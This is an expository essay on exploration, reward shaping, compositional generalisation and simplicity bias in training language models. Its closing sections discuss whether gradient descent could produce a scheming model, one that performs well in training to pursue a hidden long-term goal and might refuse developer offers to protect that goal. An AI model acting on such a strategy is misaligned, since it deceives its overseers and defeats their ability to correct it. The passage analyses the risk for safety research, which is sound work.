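The classical version of this problem is the combination lock, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses to show why exploration matters. The lock is a row of $H$ states with two actions in each. The good action leads to the next state, the bad one ends the attempt, and only the end of the row gives a reward. Choosing actions at random reaches the end of a 20-state lock about once in a million attempts. Any learner that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen has to guess all $H$ actions correctly in a single attempt, so the time it needs grows exponentially with $H$.

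A learner that keeps track of states does far better. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a learner can try a new action whenever it returns to a state. With two actions per state, it opens the 20-state lock after at most 20 failures. But the learner must be able to recognise the states. A language model rarely writes the same partial solution twice, and a new one doesn't show whether it will lead to a correct answer. The same paper proves that no method can efficiently learn certain locks whose states the learner sees only through varied observations, even under some favourable assumptions.

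Solving shorter locks first also helps. *TorsionNet* (2020) calculates that random exploration needs on the order of $2^T$ samples to solve a lock of length $T$, while a learner that first solves locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on needs only about $T^3$. For $T=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 samples instead of about a million.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to the goal, but careless additions can change which behaviour is best. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

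Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions are safe. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma\le1$ makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of $T$ moves, all the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same whatever the learner does, so the best policy stays the best. With $\gamma=1$, riding away from the goal costs exactly what riding toward it earned, and a loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change can make a worse policy optimal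 in some environments.

The policy gradient above weights a whole attempt by its total reward. Because of the cancellation, safe shaping changes every total by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the expected gradient. It does help learners that evaluate an action partly by what happens right after it. For these learners, Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or subgoals can greatly shorten learning.

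The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which a learner may never find. In the locks of *PC-PG* (2020), random actions reach the high reward with probability $10^{-H}$. Each correct move incurs a small penalty of $1/H$, while dead ends incur none. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, solved the lock with $H=2$ but failed on longer ones because the penalties led it into the dead ends. The paper's method, which directs exploration toward new states, succeeded at every length tested.

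#### Rewarding each step

Process supervision checks every step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision checks only the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two for training reward models, which score solutions to maths problems, and tested each model by using it to pick the best of 500 solutions. Training on step labels led to better choices than training on outcomes for every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

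*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) seems to disagree, finding that outcome supervision doesn't inherently need more data than process supervision. But this result requires good coverage, which roughly means that the data already include enough of the behaviour a good policy would produce. A model whose attempts all fail doesn't provide such data. The result also concerns how much information the data contain, not how easily gradient descent can use it.

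### Tasks that the starting model never solves

A model can be rewarded often and still learn little from the rewards. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of points. The model is given the links in arbitrary order and one starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains that point. It can write any number of intermediate points, and the reward depends only on the end it reaches. Random guessing is right half the time. But if the starting point is far from the end, a correct first step hardly changes where an otherwise random walk finishes, so the successes contain little information about that step.

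Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain link by link, in polynomial time, if enough training examples start near the end of the chain. It can then also follow longer chains. Without such examples, its behaviour stays almost the same even after exponentially long training. This agrees with the earlier theory that learning from verifiable rewards is efficient only when partly correct chains already raise the chance of success.

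In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths in path-star graphs with ten arms of length ten. The model could write out its search before answering, but before training it never found the path. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, and neither did three methods meant to give better feedback or more varied attempts. Two of these methods score a step by how much it raises the success rate of the attempts that continue from it. When all those attempts fail, every step scores zero, so the model gets no more feedback than it would from the final reward alone.

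Easier graphs solved the problem without any change to the algorithm, but only if they required the same kind of search:

| Graphs mixed equally with the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Five arms of length five | The model learned the task |
| Two arms of length five | No success: the model tried two arms and then gave an answer |
| Five arms of length two | No success: the model looked up a link and did not backtrack |

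A model trained only on the easier graphs, which had five arms of length five, got about 65 per cent of the hard graphs right, so it had evidently learned a procedure that works on both. In the other two mixtures, the model could earn the reward on the easy half with a shortcut that was useless on the hard half.

#### Partial rewards for programs

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of programming tasks called DELTA for the same purpose. Some of them come from a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to a strip of coloured tape. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions before. In one family of tasks, the factory had to accept robots whose tape contained a particular colour pattern. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100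 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Even with an average success rate of one in 4,000, it would very likely have succeeded at least once.

Rewarding the model only when a program passed all the test cases produced no learning. Rewarding the fraction of test cases passed worked at first, but the score levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, under 1 per cent of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

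A fully correct program also earns the highest partial reward, so the partial reward did not change which programs were best. But a program can pass many tests without being close to a correct one, which may be why the partial score levelled off. The partial reward was useful because it produced the first rare successes, which the all-or-nothing reward could then make more common.

The method failed on a harder family, where the partial reward rose a little but no program passed every test. When easier tasks replaced the partial rewards, practice on recognising other colour patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, but practice on tasks of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

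*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) changes the form of the answer instead. It selects maths problems that a model fails 64 times in a row, on which ordinary GRPO brings little or no improvement. Rewriting them in easier answer formats raised accuracy, and training on the model's correct solutions then improved accuracy on the original problems too. However, a model can fail 64 times in a row on a problem it is capable of solving. If its chance of success on each attempt were one in 1,024, it would do so 94 per cent of the time.

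### Composing functions that a model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether outcome rewards can teach composition once a model knows the parts. They gave meaningless names to 25 operations on strings, such as removing repeated letters or reversing the order of words, and taught each one separately to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then practised on some of the operations, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used the others, nested up to eight deep.

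Training on single operations brought accuracy on those to about 90 per cent, but left it near zero on three or more nested operations. Training on two nested operations raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 per cent on three and from 1 to 15 per cent on four, although the model had never trained on more than two.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method that samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. On the same pairs, rejection fine-tuning improved accuracy on three nested operations by less than one percentage point. Both methods learn from the model's own successes, but reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely and samples new attempts much more often. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

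Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On three nested operations, the starting model mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After training, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes within a single operation.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Models that had learned the basic Countdown skill solved 17 per cent of three-number problems without the string training and 35 per cent with it. A model with the string training but without the basic Countdown skill failed completely. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), a separate study of Countdown, found that models learned shallow, balanced combinations before deep, lopsided ones.

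*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on composed tasks improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helps less with composed tasks. The results also depend on the type of task. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on the separate maths skills they had practised but mostly failed on problems that combined them. But when Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems in several unseen combinations. They suggest that a program can often combine two skills by merging two pieces of code, whereas the maths problems require a new line of reasoning.

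### Whether reinforcement learning creates new compositions

Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the best-known sceptical case. It finds that models trained with reinforcement learning produce solutions already found among the starting model's samples, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In Sun and colleagues' summary, the starting model does as well or better when $k$ is large. If so, reinforcement learning would only make existing solutions more likely.

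Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests use problems the starting model can already solve with enough attempts. They saw the same shrinking gap on problems with one or two operations, but with five nested operations, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Sun and colleagues' puzzle results are also hard to explain as a simple preference for familiar solutions, since the starting model had produced no solutions.

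In other experiments, reinforcement learning helped only after supervised training on examples of composition. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve single arithmetic problems and then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. It improved substantially if its supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had seen only single problems. The paper describes this result as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

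*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports an even stricter limit. Its models had to work out from examples which program, built from 119 basic operations, turns one coloured grid into another. After supervised training on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no two-step solutions. Supervised training on two-step programs did produce them, provided no single operation could do the same job. With 250 such examples, the model solved 33.6 per cent of two-step problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it didn't improve results on problems that needed three or four steps.

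The models' starting success rates probably explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve many two-operation problems in repeated attempts, so training on pairs of operations produced rewards from the beginning. Ma and Anand's model, trained on single operations, solved no two-step problems in 64 attempts.

The tasks also differ in whether the model is told which operations to use. Yuan and colleagues' prompts list the operations in order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's model has to find the right ones among 119, which give up to 14,161 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples. Skill at carrying out two steps helps with a third, but it doesn't reduce the number of triples to search. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar split in work by Qin and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning mainly made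 models more reliable on problems they already knew how to approach, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar ones.

Some of the dispute is about the word "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning can only change how likely each solution is. This change can be modest for short chains. If the model has even odds of getting each step right, a thousand attempts will often find a ten-step solution, but the chance of solving a 50-step problem is about one in $10^{15}$ per attempt. If training on shorter chains raises the accuracy of each step to 99 per cent, the model solves the 50-step problem more than half the time. No practical number of samples from the starting model would give the same chance of success.

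## What this implies about which algorithms training finds

Training data rarely determine a single algorithm, because many functions fit the same examples and a network can usually compute each of them in several ways. One view is that gradient descent tends to find the simplest function that fits the data. Another is that it finds whatever it can assemble from parts that reduce the loss early in training, even if a simpler function would also fit. These views can lead to different predictions about how a trained network will treat unfamiliar inputs and whether training could give it a disposition that nobody intended.

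### Evidence for a preference for simplicity

The usual measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, start from the probability that a network with random weights computes each possible function. The architecture determines these probabilities, which strongly favour simple functions. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, cites work on untrained networks showing that the architecture alone can explain this preference, which many researchers had attributed to SGD.

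*A brief note on simplicity bias* makes a stronger claim, based on experiments by Mingard and colleagues. The claim is that training finds each function that fits the training data perfectly about as often as you would find it by drawing random weights until they fit the data. If this were always true, the path training takes would hardly affect which function it finds.

Parity shows that training doesn't always find a simple function that fits the data. A parity of 16 out of 64 inputs is very simple, since about 49 bits are enough to specify which inputs it uses. Random draws would eventually find it, given an astronomical amount of time, because a few hundred examples rule out almost every other function that is equally simple. Yet Michaud and colleagues' networks didn't find it in two billion examples. On easier tasks, a preference for simple functions often leads to the same result as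 a preference for functions whose parts are useful on their own. A weighted sum of the inputs, for instance, is simple, and each input in it is also useful on its own. Much of the evidence for a simplicity preference therefore fits the other view as well.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that deep learning works because it searches for simple, compositional programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a computation built from small pieces that each read only a few values. His direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. One network, trained to add numbers modulo 113, placed each number on a circle and added angles. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a dog-head detector combined detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and the same edge detectors helped detect many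 objects.

Furman also points to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), in which the same network generalised well from real image labels but memorised random ones. On his account, a short program exists for the real labels but not for the random ones. He admits that such clean results from inside networks are rare and presents the whole idea as a hypothesis.

The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, and the known approximations take exponential time. Gradient descent runs in reasonable time and uses only local information, so Furman regards its success as unexplained. He suggests that the explanation lies in how weights map to functions. If simpler programs lie on fairly direct downhill paths to more complex ones, training can build a program in stages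 without searching the whole space. He calls this speculative, and nobody has yet defined precisely what a program is in a space of continuous weights. The staircase theorems prove something similar for a narrow class of targets. For parity, the path is missing or the gradient along it is extremely weak.

Commenters on the post also raised that problem. One described sparse parity and a task that networks could learn only with intermediate labels. Furman agreed and added the example of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random. An ideal learner with unlimited computation would find them, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient training method can, so training does not always find the simplest function.

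Another commenter objected that a network of fixed size is already a program of fixed length, so Furman should speak of simple functions instead. Furman replied that both the mechanism and the function matter. Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, because different changes are within reach. This reply brings him somewhat closer to the rival view. The same commenter noted that the choice of architecture and training data affects generalisation, which a universal preference for short programs would not explain. A third commenter, who had trained in program synthesis, found the thesis unsurprising and expected networks to find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest".

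### The low-hanging fruit prior

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) predicts that networks will tend to combine many shallow circuits and rules of thumb, because each one can lower the loss by itself. Suppose one solution consists of two such circuits, each with ten parameters to get right. Another solution needs only 15 parameters but doesn't lower the loss until all of them are right. If every parameter has two possible values, a search needs at most 2,048 tries to find the two circuits one after the other, and up to 32,768 to find the other solution. The first solution is easier to find even though it has more parameters. Deep algorithms can still develop if later circuits build on the outputs of earlier ones.

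The researchers tested a related prediction, that a network with two ways to solve a task will learn both. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that carried the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both at comparable rates, and its loss was about ten times lower with both circuits working than with one.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose each circuit assigns probability 1 to the correct class for 90 per cent of images and equal probability to each of ten classes for the rest. Its average loss is $0.1\ln10\approx0.23$. If the two circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1 per cent of images, and the loss falls to about 0.023.

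This changes the shape of the loss around the solution. Let $x$ and $y$ measure how far each circuit is from complete. The researchers found a valley along each axis that slopes down toward the point where both circuits are complete, so a network that has learned one circuit can keep reducing its loss until it has learned the other. If either circuit were enough for a perfect score, the loss would behave like $x^2y^2$, which is zero along both axes, and training would stop after completing one circuit.

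A second network, trained on modular addition, also learned several overlapping circuits. But the circuits often appeared in pairs or triples, whereas a purely greedy search should usually add them one at a time. Neither experiment tested the post's central claim, because neither included a shorter solution whose parts are useless on their own.

### A case where the two views disagree

The product model can supply such a test on paper. Suppose the training examples come in 12 equally common kinds, and let an output of 1 stand for a correct answer. The network can learn a separate rule for each kind, with strengths $b_1,\dots,b_{12}$ that start at zero. It can also learn one general algorithm with $k$ parts, which works for every kind but contributes only the product of its parts:

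$$L=\frac1{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\tfrac12\,(1-w_1w_2\cdots w_k-b_j)^2 .$$

With six parts, the general algorithm has half as many numbers to learn as the 12 rules, so a preference for simplicity favours it. But each rule lowers the loss by itself, whereas each part hardly lowers it without the others.

Let $E$ be the remaining error added up during training. Each rule grows to $E/12$, while the parts follow $dw/dE=w^{k-1}$. Six parts that start at 0.1 escape when $E$ reaches about 2,500, which is also their escape time in the product model. But the rules remove all the error by the time $E$ reaches 12. The table gives the general algorithm's share of the final output.

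| Parts in the general algorithm | Parts start at 0.1 | Parts start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 29% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 88% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 69% |

The loss reaches zero in every case, so we cannot tell from the training data which solution the network has learned. We could tell by testing it on a thirteenth kind of example, because no rule covers that kind and the network's output there comes only from the general algorithm.

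More varied data and weight decay both help the general algorithm. With more varied data, the network needs more rules, so the error lasts longer. With 10,000 kinds of example, a general algorithm with six parts starting at 0.1 eventually supplies three quarters of the output. Weight decay constantly pulls every weight slightly toward zero, and Furman says it drives the late switch from memorising to generalising in modular addition. In this model, it raises the general algorithm's share to about 90 per cent when the algorithm has two or three parts. With four or six parts starting at 0.1, the parts are still so weak when the network finishes learning the rules that weight decay shrinks them instead.

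So simplicity can decide the outcome here, but only if the parts of the simple solution have already grown enough. The percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what real networks will do, because real networks have many more routes to a solution and these routes share weights.

### Whether training could produce a scheming model

The same disagreement affects a central question in AI safety. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. This requires several parts:

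- a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards the results of the model's actions
- situational awareness, meaning that the model understands it is in training
- the ability to reason that performing well now will serve the goal later.

If a function's parts help during training only once all of them are present, gradient descent may never assemble them. Wheaton makes a similar argument about pretraining in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The loss scores each word separately, so training doesn't reward doing worse on the current word to do better on a later one, and long-term goals are unlikely to develop. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where one reward can follow a long series of actions and planning ahead helps within the episode.

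The opposing answer is that ordinary tasks already reward most of the parts. A model that plans, understands its own situation and pursues goals will do better at many kinds of useful work, and training would only have to combine these abilities to produce scheming. Suppose scheming contributes $\Delta\,g\,a\,r$ to the reward, where $\Delta$ is the gain from fully developed scheming and $g$, $a$ and $r$ are the strengths of the long-term goal, the awareness and the reasoning. If all three strengths are 0.1, the gradient on $g$ is $0.01\Delta$. If ordinary training has already brought $a$ and $r$ close to 1, the gradient is nearly $\Delta$, and the plateau disappears.

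This calculation assumes that a slightly longer-term goal brings slightly more reward, which may be false. *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* gives the example of a model that is curious about things within an episode. Extending its curiosity a little further into the future need not lead to scheming, especially if training could still modify the model within that time. The paper also doubts that any tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family would make him care about the distant future. In these cases, $\Delta$ is zero for small changes, however strong the other parts are.

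#### Goals that arise for other reasons

The objection has much less force if the long-term goal arises independently. A model trained to collect gold coins might learn the goal of getting gold coins over all time, because its training didn't distinguish this from getting them within the episode. Once it understands its situation, it could start to scheme without further pressure from the gradient. Carlsmith considers this the more common story.

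He also thinks its weak point is the assumption that such a goal would be long-term and ambitious enough. Developers can offer the model more coins later if it gives up some now, and penalise it for accepting. But this works reliably only before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, a scheming model might refuse the offer to protect its goal.

#### Nearby goals and simple goals

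In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith considers whether training itself could create scheming. He calls the need for gradual improvement "a relatively strong objection", but not a decisive one. People have poor intuitions about which small steps are possible in a space with billions of dimensions, and he recalls that some once thought eyes could not evolve. If small steps can lead to scheming, the number of suitable goals becomes a concern, because very many long-term goals could motivate scheming and one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has.

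However, earlier training has already pushed the model toward the behaviour developers reward. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty may take a smaller change than redirecting short-term habits toward a distant goal. As in the example with 12 rules, the easier correction would also remove the error that might otherwise have trained the model to scheme. If the model already earns the maximum reward, there is no error left to train scheming.

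A preference for simplicity points the other way, toward scheming. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asks which kind of model gradient descent favours. Because so many goals can motivate scheming, the simplest of them is probably simpler than the goal that developers intended. Carlsmith accepts this but estimates that the difference is tiny. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. A very strong preference for simplicity would imply that a model could end up pursuing the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training, but Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction.

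#### How hard the parts are to join

Experiments on composition suggest that models can have trouble joining parts they already have. Karmim and colleagues' models knew nearly all the single facts but could hardly ever combine two of them. Written reasoning largely removes this obstacle, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on multi-hop questions. A model that can reason in writing might therefore join a long-term goal to its knowledge of training without learning a new circuit to do so. Developers would then have some chance of reading the plan, provided the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A model that had to do all of this in a single pass would face the same limits as on other multi-step tasks.

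Gradient descent struggles to learn parts that are not useful on their own, which gives some reason to doubt that training would build scheming from scratch. This is a much weaker reason to doubt that scheming would emerge in a capable model that already has a long-term goal.

### Forecasting composite abilities

A composite ability is most likely to appear soon when ordinary tasks already reward each of its parts, the parts store their results in compatible forms, and some training examples reward the combination. The model then only has to learn to connect the parts, and gradient descent can have a signal for this from the start. If the model can write out its reasoning, it may combine the parts with little or no further training. An ability is unlikely to emerge just from more of the same data if several of its parts are missing and none of them reduces the loss on its own.

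Forecasters can test whether a model has already learned the parts by training it on a small number of examples of the combination. If it learns the combination, it probably had the parts already. Failure is weaker evidence that the parts are missing, because they may exist in a form that later layers cannot use. A model that fails to learn an ability with one training method may also learn it once developers add easier tasks, label the steps or let the network reuse its layers.

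Timing is harder to predict, even for a fixed method. In the product model with six parts, halving their starting strength makes the wait 16 times longer, so a modest error in measuring that strength causes a very large error in the predicted wait. The flat loss curve also gives little warning. For most real abilities, nobody knows how many parts are missing or which of them already help.
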